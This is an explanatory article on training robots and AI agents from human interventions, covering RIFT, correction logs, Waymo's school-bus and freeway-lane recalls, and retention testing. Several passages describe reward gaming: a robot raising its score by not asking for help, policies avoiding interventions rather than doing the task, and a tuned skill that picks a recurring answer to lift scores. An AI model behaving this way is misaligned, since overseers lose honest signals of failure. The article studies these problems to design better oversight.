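If developers give a robot −1 for every intervention, including those it requested, it can raise its score by not asking for help. Developers who penalise interventions should therefore exempt those the robot requested, or penalise them much less than a failure.

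### Staying close to the earlier policy

The paper's remedy is Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), which trains the policy to avoid interventions without changing more than necessary. Over a whole run, it maximises

−(interventions) − ω × (departure from the earlier policy)

with later steps counting slightly less. The departure measures how far the new policy's action probabilities differ from those of the earlier policy, and ω sets how much that difference matters.

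Suppose the earlier policy usually tries to land but descends too fast in 40 percent of runs. The table compares leaving that policy unchanged with two ways of avoiding interventions. The departures are invented to show how the score works.

| Behaviour | Interventions per run | Departure | Score with ω = 0 | Score with ω = 0.001 | Score with ω = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
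| Lands more slowly | 0 | 5 | 0 | −0.005 | −0.5 |
| Stays high | 0 | 50 | 0 | −0.05 | −5 |

With ω = 0, which corresponds to RLIF, landing slowly and staying high have the same score. With ω = 0.001, landing slowly is best because it requires a smaller change. With ω = 0.1, the penalty for even that change is too large, so the lander keeps its old behavior. In the paper's experiments, RIFT performed close to its best across a 10- to 100-fold range of ω, so developers may not need to tune ω precisely.

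The supervisor in these experiments could only stop the run and never showed the lander what to do. The researchers delayed the stops, left some out and added unnecessary ones, then tested each trained policy without a supervisor.

| Stops during training | RLIF landed successfully | RIFT landed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and immediate | 62–66% | 99% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Missing at 99% of the steps that called for one | 20% | 95% |
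| Unnecessary stops in 80% of runs | 47% | 92% |
| Unnecessary stops in 99% of runs | 59% | 61% |

RIFT still worked well when some stops were missing, because the remaining ones still trained the policy in the right direction. Unnecessary stops did more harm because each one ended the run early, which gave the policy less practice with whatever came next.

RIFT can also find solutions that nobody demonstrated. In one test, the supervisor's rule stopped descents that the expert would have made. RIFT's policy learned to descend more slowly than the expert and sometimes circled back for a second attempt.

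RIFT depends on what its starting policy has learned. To test this, the researchers trained a starting policy only to avoid interventions. It landed successfully almost half the time, and further training with RIFT barely changed that. Staying close to this policy gave RIFT no new information, because the policy had learned only from the interventions. If the starting policy chooses every action with equal probability, RIFT is the same as RLIF. Developers should therefore start RIFT from a policy that has learned something about the task from another source, such as demonstrations.

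The supervision must also cover the important dangers. When the supervisor watched only the lander's horizontal movement, some of RIFT's policies crashed into the ground.

All of these supervisors were simulated, and the training was much longer than most people could supervise. Each policy trained for 2.5 million steps, which would take a person almost 14 hours to watch at 50 steps per second.

### Choosing which records to keep

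Which records developers should keep depends on the training method. HG-DAgger copies every action in its data, so it discards the robot's own actions. RECAP can keep failures because each action has a label. On the T-shirt task, Amin and colleagues also trained a policy on RECAP's data with a method that copies actions with a higher advantage more strongly and gives the rest little weight. That policy succeeded at a reasonable rate but worked much more slowly than RECAP's. If developers can label actions reliably, this result favours keeping poor actions over discarding them, though it comes from only one task.

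A useful log also records who had control, who started the intervention, whether anyone was watching and how the task ended. Developers can then treat each part of a run differently.

| Part of the record | How to use it |
|---|---|
| Corrections by a skilled supervisor | Copy them, with extra weight |
| Corrections by an unskilled supervisor | Judge them by what happened next |
| Actions just before a takeover | Never copy them; keep them as bad examples |
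| Other actions in a run with a known result | Judge them by their effect on progress |
| Actions that a supervisor watched without stepping in | Treat them as weak evidence of approval |
| Actions nobody watched, result unknown | Don't copy them |
| Actions that a guard blocked | Keep them as bad examples, after removing false alarms |

Developers have to decide how long "just before a takeover" lasts. If a supervisor takes one second to react and the robot makes 50 decisions per second, the mistake may have come 50 steps before the takeover. RLIF penalises only the last of these steps directly, which may explain why it did badly when stops came 32 steps late. Developers can measure typical reaction times in a simulator and mark a period at least that long.

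Researchers also have to decide how to record the end of a run. If they record a supervisor's stop as the end of the task, the learning algorithm treats further reward as impossible, so the stop itself acts as a penalty. In one RIFT experiment, this made the policy avoid interventions and fail at the task even though the researchers had set the penalty for interventions to zero. They solved the problem by recording the stop as a break in the data, after which the task could have continued.

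### Weighting the records

Corrections usually make up a small part of a log, so they may have little effect unless they are given extra weight. Suppose a log contains 2,000 steps of corrections, 500 steps from just before takeovers and 97,500 steps of acceptable driving. If developers leave out the 500 steps and sample the rest evenly, corrections will make up about 2 percent of the training examples. If they draw half of the examples from the corrections, each corrective step will appear about 49 times as often as an ordinary one. The policy will learn the corrections faster, but it may also memorise the particular trolleys and corridors in them or get worse at ordinary driving.

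Weights can also depend on how surprising a mistake was. *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that shows a teacher its plan when it is uncertain, and sometimes at random. If the teacher approves the plan, it becomes a new demonstration. If not, the teacher shows the robot what to do. The system gives each record a priority based on whether the plan was right, how uncertain the robot was and how old the record is.

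The paper's formula and settings give these priorities, where 0.1 means the robot was confident and 0.9 means it was very uncertain.

| Record | Plan was wrong | Plan was right |
|---|---|---|
| New, uncertainty 0.1 | 1.88 | 0.12 |
| New, uncertainty 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Oldest, uncertainty 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

A new, confident mistake gets the highest priority because the robot probably wouldn't have asked for help with it, and a new, confident success gets the lowest because the robot has little left to learn from it. The gap narrows as records age because the policy has changed, which makes its old confidence a less reliable guide to what it can do now. The system raises the priorities to the power of 1.5 before sampling, so it draws the new, confident mistake about 61 times as often as the new, confident success. It then reduces the effect of records it draws often to limit the bias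 from this uneven sampling.

Some wrong plans can become useful training examples. If a teacher asks a robot to pack an alarm clock and it plans to pick up a toy whale, the teacher can relabel the plan as a correct answer to "pack the toy whale". In simulated packing and sorting tasks, Luijkx and colleagues' complete system matched or outperformed three similar methods with far fewer teacher demonstrations. It did particularly well with objects missing from its usual instructions, because relabelled mistakes had given it examples of them.

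Approved plans save the supervisor time, but they are reliable training data only if the supervisor checked them. Developers can test this, as in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, by occasionally showing supervisors a plan the developers know is wrong, without carrying it out. If a supervisor approves many of these plans, that supervisor's approvals should get little weight, but their corrections may still be worth copying.

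## Checking whether the correction lasted

A policy can train on a correction and later lose it. How long a correction is likely to last depends partly on where the system stores it.

### Places to keep a correction

Suppose a programming agent is about to try out new code on a company's live database, and the user tells it to use the test database instead. That correction could end up in any of five places.

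| Where the correction is kept | Example | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | The user rejects one command | The agent proposes a similar command an hour later |
| The current session | The user explains which database to use | The session ends, or the software shortens a long conversation and drops the explanation |
| A memory file or written rule | A note says to use the test database | The agent fails to load the note, someone changes it, or a new model interprets it differently |
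| A software patch | An engineer blocks the agent's access to the live database | A later release changes code that the patch relied on |
| The model's weights | Developers train the model on the correction | Further training weakens it, or the company switches to a model that never trained on it |

Rejecting a command helps only the person who rejected it, and only once. A patch or a retrained model can help every user for years, but a mistaken correction can affect just as many people for just as long. For example, a patch that blocked the agent's access to every live database would also prevent maintenance that another user had requested.

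The only reliable way to check whether a correction lasted is to watch what the agent does, because it may not use a correction that it has stored. For example, a note can be in the right folder while the agent goes on using the live database.

### Notes that carry over badly

Agents that keep notes can carry a user's correction into later sessions, but they sometimes apply it much too broadly. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, models treated permission for minor chores as permission for tasks with far higher stakes.

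A note can also fail when the company changes the model. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 720,000 runs of language-model agents. Its "interventions" are automated changes to an agent, such as error feedback or a "skill", a set of written instructions that the agent reads before a task. An automatic method had tuned one skill to raise the score of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on questions about supplied passages. When the researchers gave the skill to the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, that model's accuracy fell from 62.0 to 13.6 percent.

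With the skill, 74 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses still contained a correct answer, compared with 77 percent without it. But the skill made the model fill the answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts. Error feedback didn't help because the worksheet's format was valid and produced no error. The skill was poor to begin with, since it also lowered Qwen's own accuracy from 59.3 to 44.0 percent in the same set-up, though it made almost no difference to two Claude Sonnet models.

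Changes to the surrounding software can also make an instruction less useful. An 18-word instruction to give the shortest answer found in the passage raised Qwen's accuracy on another set of questions by 66 points in a bare set-up. Once the software enforced an answer format and returned errors, the same instruction added only 2 points. Jin and colleagues recommend testing every skill against no skill after a change of model or software, and deleting it if it no longer helps.

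In the same study, agents often failed to improve on a person's wording. One method started with a few human-written lines and revised them using the agent's successes and failures. The revised version did not beat the original on five of seven benchmarks. On one test of following procedures, Qwen scored 62 percent with the original and 49 percent with the revision. This is a reason to store the user's own words alongside any summary the agent writes.

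Neither experiment measured how often an ordinary user's correction lasts into the next session. A user can check a particular correction by repeating the original request in a new session without the reminder.

### Reading a fall in interventions

Companies often cite a falling intervention rate as evidence that a system has improved. Suppose a delivery robot meets 200 trolleys over 1,000 trips and would get stuck at 100 of them without help. Its supervisor steps in 90 times and misses the other 10. The table shows several ways the number of interventions could fall by half.

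| What changed | Trolleys met | Failures without help | Interventions | Failures nobody prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| The policy improved | 200 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| The route became easier | 100 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| The supervisor watched less closely, or the robot asked less readily | 200 | 100 | 45 | 55 |

The company could detect the inattentive supervisor or the changed threshold by counting unprevented failures. It also has to count trolleys to tell a better policy from an easier route, because the improved policy fails at 25 percent of them, while the old policy still fails at 50 percent on the easier route.

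Data on real agents show why the extra counts matter. In Anthropic's data on companies that build their own agents with its models, people were involved in 87 percent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and the people with the hardest tasks may also give agents the most independence. Less human involvement therefore didn't indicate that the work was easy or that the agent had mastered it.

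A change in who uses a system can also shift the figures. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew until mid-January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Similar changes in users and tasks could alter an intervention rate even if the agent stayed the same.

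Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions alone could mean that staff had stopped paying attention, but inattention would be more likely to lower the success rate.

The second measure still leaves some doubt because Claude judged both how hard each task was and whether it had succeeded, so a change in its grading could have affected the result. The intervention figure also covers all sessions, while the success figure covers only the hardest tasks. Anthropic was releasing new models and improving the product during this period, so the corrections staff made may not have contributed to the gain. To find out, Anthropic would have to give a later version of Claude the tasks that people had corrected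 and have it do them without help.

### Waymo's school-bus fix

Waymo's trouble with school buses began when a software update broke something its cars had been doing correctly. The company explains the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, the company released software that changed how the cars predict what others on the road will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

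The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. According to the company, the cars no longer prioritize moving out of the way over staying still for a school bus. Waymo didn't say in its filing whether engineers did this by changing a rule or retraining a model.

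Austin's school district soon questioned the fix. In a letter described by The Robot Report, the district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo had assured it that updates would solve the problem. Because the update reached the fleet gradually, some of those five may have involved cars that didn't yet have it. Waymo said the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

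On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. Every car already had the update, so the recall only documented the defect and its remedy. Waymo also held a data-collection day with the Austin district. By early January, the district's count of incidents had reached 20, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). The NTSB then recorded the district's reports of further incidents on 12 and 14 January.

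The car in the 12 January incident moved only after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer, so the incident doesn't show that the November fix had stopped working. The fix dealt with cars whose software classified them as blocking the bus, and it could have worked perfectly while cars passed buses for other reasons. A team that tested only for the original cause would have recorded a success. Children boarding a bus need cars to stay still regardless of what might make them move, so the test also has to check whether the cars stay still.

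In November 2026, when the regulator opened its inquiry into the fix, most of the incidents it had identified had happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The regulator will also try to find out what caused these later incidents.

The fix may have made incidents less frequent, even though most of those counted came after it. Only eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the update, whereas the regulator's earlier investigation stayed open for almost a year afterwards. If there had been 20 incidents before and 30 in the following 50 weeks, the rate would have fallen from 2.5 a week to 0.6. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the real numbers aren't public, since the total is hidden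 in the regulator's filing.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and not every violation leads to a citation. Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring, and nobody had issued a citation for it.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

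Waymo's cars also kept entering closed freeway lanes after the company tried to stop them. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the cars drove past closure signs into construction zones around Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

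In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter freeway construction zones. It restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). On 16 June, Waymo began installing new software to detect and avoid the zones, according to an updated summary of the recall (2026).

The incidents resumed in the autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, counts at least eight between 1 October and 6 November, the day Waymo updated the software again to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. A few days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

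California restricted Waymo's freeway driving on 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles attributes the decision to "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, which continued after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The three latest incursions were on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The department also cited a car that appeared to try to get past a police vehicle holding back traffic.

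Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 19 November, it filed one recall for closed lanes and another for intersections where people direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Waymo called the recalls "standard steps" in its approach to safety. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and said it was still developing a remedy, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

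The restrictions protected workers immediately, because a car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. But a month without incidents under the restrictions was no evidence that the cars had learned to recognise cones. The real test of the fix came when the cars returned to freeways.

Judging the June fix also requires counting the later incidents separately by driving-system generation. They involved both fifth- and sixth-generation systems, but the June recall covered only the fifth. Separate counts would help show whether the fix failed in the cars that received it or whether the newer system had a similar fault.

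California will keep its restriction until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. KQED reports that the order covers testing as well as ordinary service, so Waymo will probably have to gather much of its evidence in simulators, on closed tracks or in other states. That evidence will be convincing only if the tests include the kinds of closure the cars missed.

### Fixing an error but not the task

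Software agents can fix a reported error and still get the task wrong. Jin and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B spreadsheet tasks, reported any errors to it, and let it try again up to three times. In the runs without an added skill, 73 percent produced an error that the model could see. It fixed the error in 65 percent of those runs but finished with a correct workbook in only 22 percent of them.

Suppose a formula refers to a sheet that doesn't exist. The agent corrects the sheet's name and the error message disappears, but the formula may still add up the wrong column. A log that recorded "error resolved" would make the correction look three times as successful as it was.

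Some feedback doesn't even lead to a fix on the current task. On a set of programming tasks, the model detected an error in at least 70 percent of runs but repaired it in no more than 2 percent of those runs, because the test results were too coarse to show what was wrong. A person's feedback may fail for the same reason if it only tells an agent that its work is wrong.

These repairs were automatic and happened within a single run, so they don't measure whether an agent remembers a person's correction. But they show that a retention test should check the finished task. An agent taught by a supervisor to correct the sheet's name could repeat that step for months and still produce bad workbooks.

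### A test for retention

A team can begin by replaying the original case with nobody available to help. It should leave a guard on if the test could do harm, but count each action the guard blocks as a failure. The replay also has to respond to what the system does. A recording of the Austin bus could show whether a car recognises the stop arms, but the team would need a simulator or a staged encounter to learn whether the car waits until the arms fold.

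One successful replay proves little, because the same system can fail once and succeed the next time. Jin and colleagues reran 53 tasks that Qwen had failed by breaking a required procedure. It succeeded on about 9 percent of them both with nothing changed and with error feedback, so a team that tested only the version with feedback might have credited the feedback with successes that came from chance. Running the old version the same number of times as the new one guards against this mistake. If the old version gets past the trolley half of the time, it has only a 3 percent chance of passing five replays in a row.

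Next, the team should vary the case. Some variants should leave the right action unchanged, such as a different make of school bus or a darker street. Others should change it, such as a parked bus with its stop arms folded. A car that stayed stopped near any school bus would pass every test with extended arms, and only the test with the parked bus would show that it had learned the wrong rule.

Jin and colleagues found an example of such a wrong lesson in a set of 124 multiple-choice mathematics questions. One recurring option was the correct answer to 53 of them. An automatic method developed a skill from the agent's own attempts, and that skill included a rule for picking that option. The skill raised Qwen's accuracy on those 53 questions from 11.2 to 71.5 percent but lowered it on the other 71 from 52.7 to 43.7 percent. Overall accuracy rose from about 35 to 56 percent, which hid the decline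 on the questions where the rule didn't work.

The team should then recheck what the system could already do, including every earlier correction. This step detects forgetting, as when the agents in the Pong experiment drifted back towards the forbidden area. It might also have caught the school-bus fault before Waymo released its new prediction software. The team should therefore keep each corrected case in the test set and rerun it before every release, even if the release seems unrelated.

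The results should show gains and losses separately. The next table compares Jin and colleagues' runs before and after they added error feedback and retries, with the results for all four models combined.

| Type of task | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing spreadsheets | 1,046 | 401 | +4.8 points |
| Answering from a supplied passage | 736 | 140 | +4.1 points |
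| Answering by searching | 770 | 432 | +2.3 points |
| Multiple-choice mathematics | 410 | 442 | −0.5 points |

Chance accounts for some of the changes in both directions. Still, a team that looked only at the last column would see a modest gain on spreadsheets and miss the 401 tasks that stopped working. If any of those tasks involved irreversible actions, the change could have done more harm than good.

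### How many trials are enough

If a system fails with probability f on each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is

(1 − f)ⁿ

A system that fails 1 percent of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent, chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, and a system that fails more often has a smaller chance. If a system completes all 300 without a failure, the team can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 percent.

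After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/n. Twenty such trials show only that the rate is below about 14 percent (the approximation gives 15), and showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. If one trial fails, the team needs more trials to support the same 1 percent limit, about 475 in total with no further failures.

The number of tasks needed also depends on the decision. Jin and colleagues found that 20 labelled tasks were enough to choose between a small model and a stronger one for each benchmark. Choosing this way scored higher than always using the stronger model and cost 36 percent less. But 20 tasks are too few to show that a rare, dangerous failure has gone away.

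It is easy to overcount independent trials. If a team tests a robot ten times in each of 30 corridors, and the robot always does the same thing in a given corridor, the team has 300 results but only 30 independent ones. A perfect record then puts the failure rate below about 10 percent. The trials also have to resemble real use, because 300 successes in daylight don't establish a limit on the failure rate at night.

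Even a limit of 1 percent may be far too loose. If a fleet met 1,000 loading school buses a week, a 1 percent failure rate would mean ten illegal passes. For failures this serious, tests before release can only rule out the worst versions, and the rest of the evidence has to come from careful monitoring.

### Monitoring after release

Waymo's figures give a sense of how long monitoring takes. The company linked 12 citations over about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week, to the original school-bus fault. Suppose its cars kept meeting as many buses and the police stayed as likely to cite them. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of two school weeks without a citation would have been about 3 percent, so a team could have had early evidence of some improvement within two weeks. To show that the rate had fallen by at least 90 percent, the team would have needed about 18 school weeks without a citation,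 or half a school year.

Monitors need to count the opportunities for failure as well as the failures. NHTSA noted in October 2025 that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, but most of those miles involve no school bus. It would be better to divide failures by the number of times a car met a bus with its stop arms out or, on freeways, by the number of closed lanes the cars approached.

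The team also has to look for failures that nobody reported. In Jin and colleagues' study, 89 percent of the failures that remained after feedback and retries left no visible sign, such as an error message or a refusal to answer. The team therefore has to inspect a random sample of finished work, including runs in which the system never asked for help. If an old mistake appears in the sample, the team should first find out whether the system lost the correction or made the same mistake in a new way, because restoring the correction will help only if it was lost.
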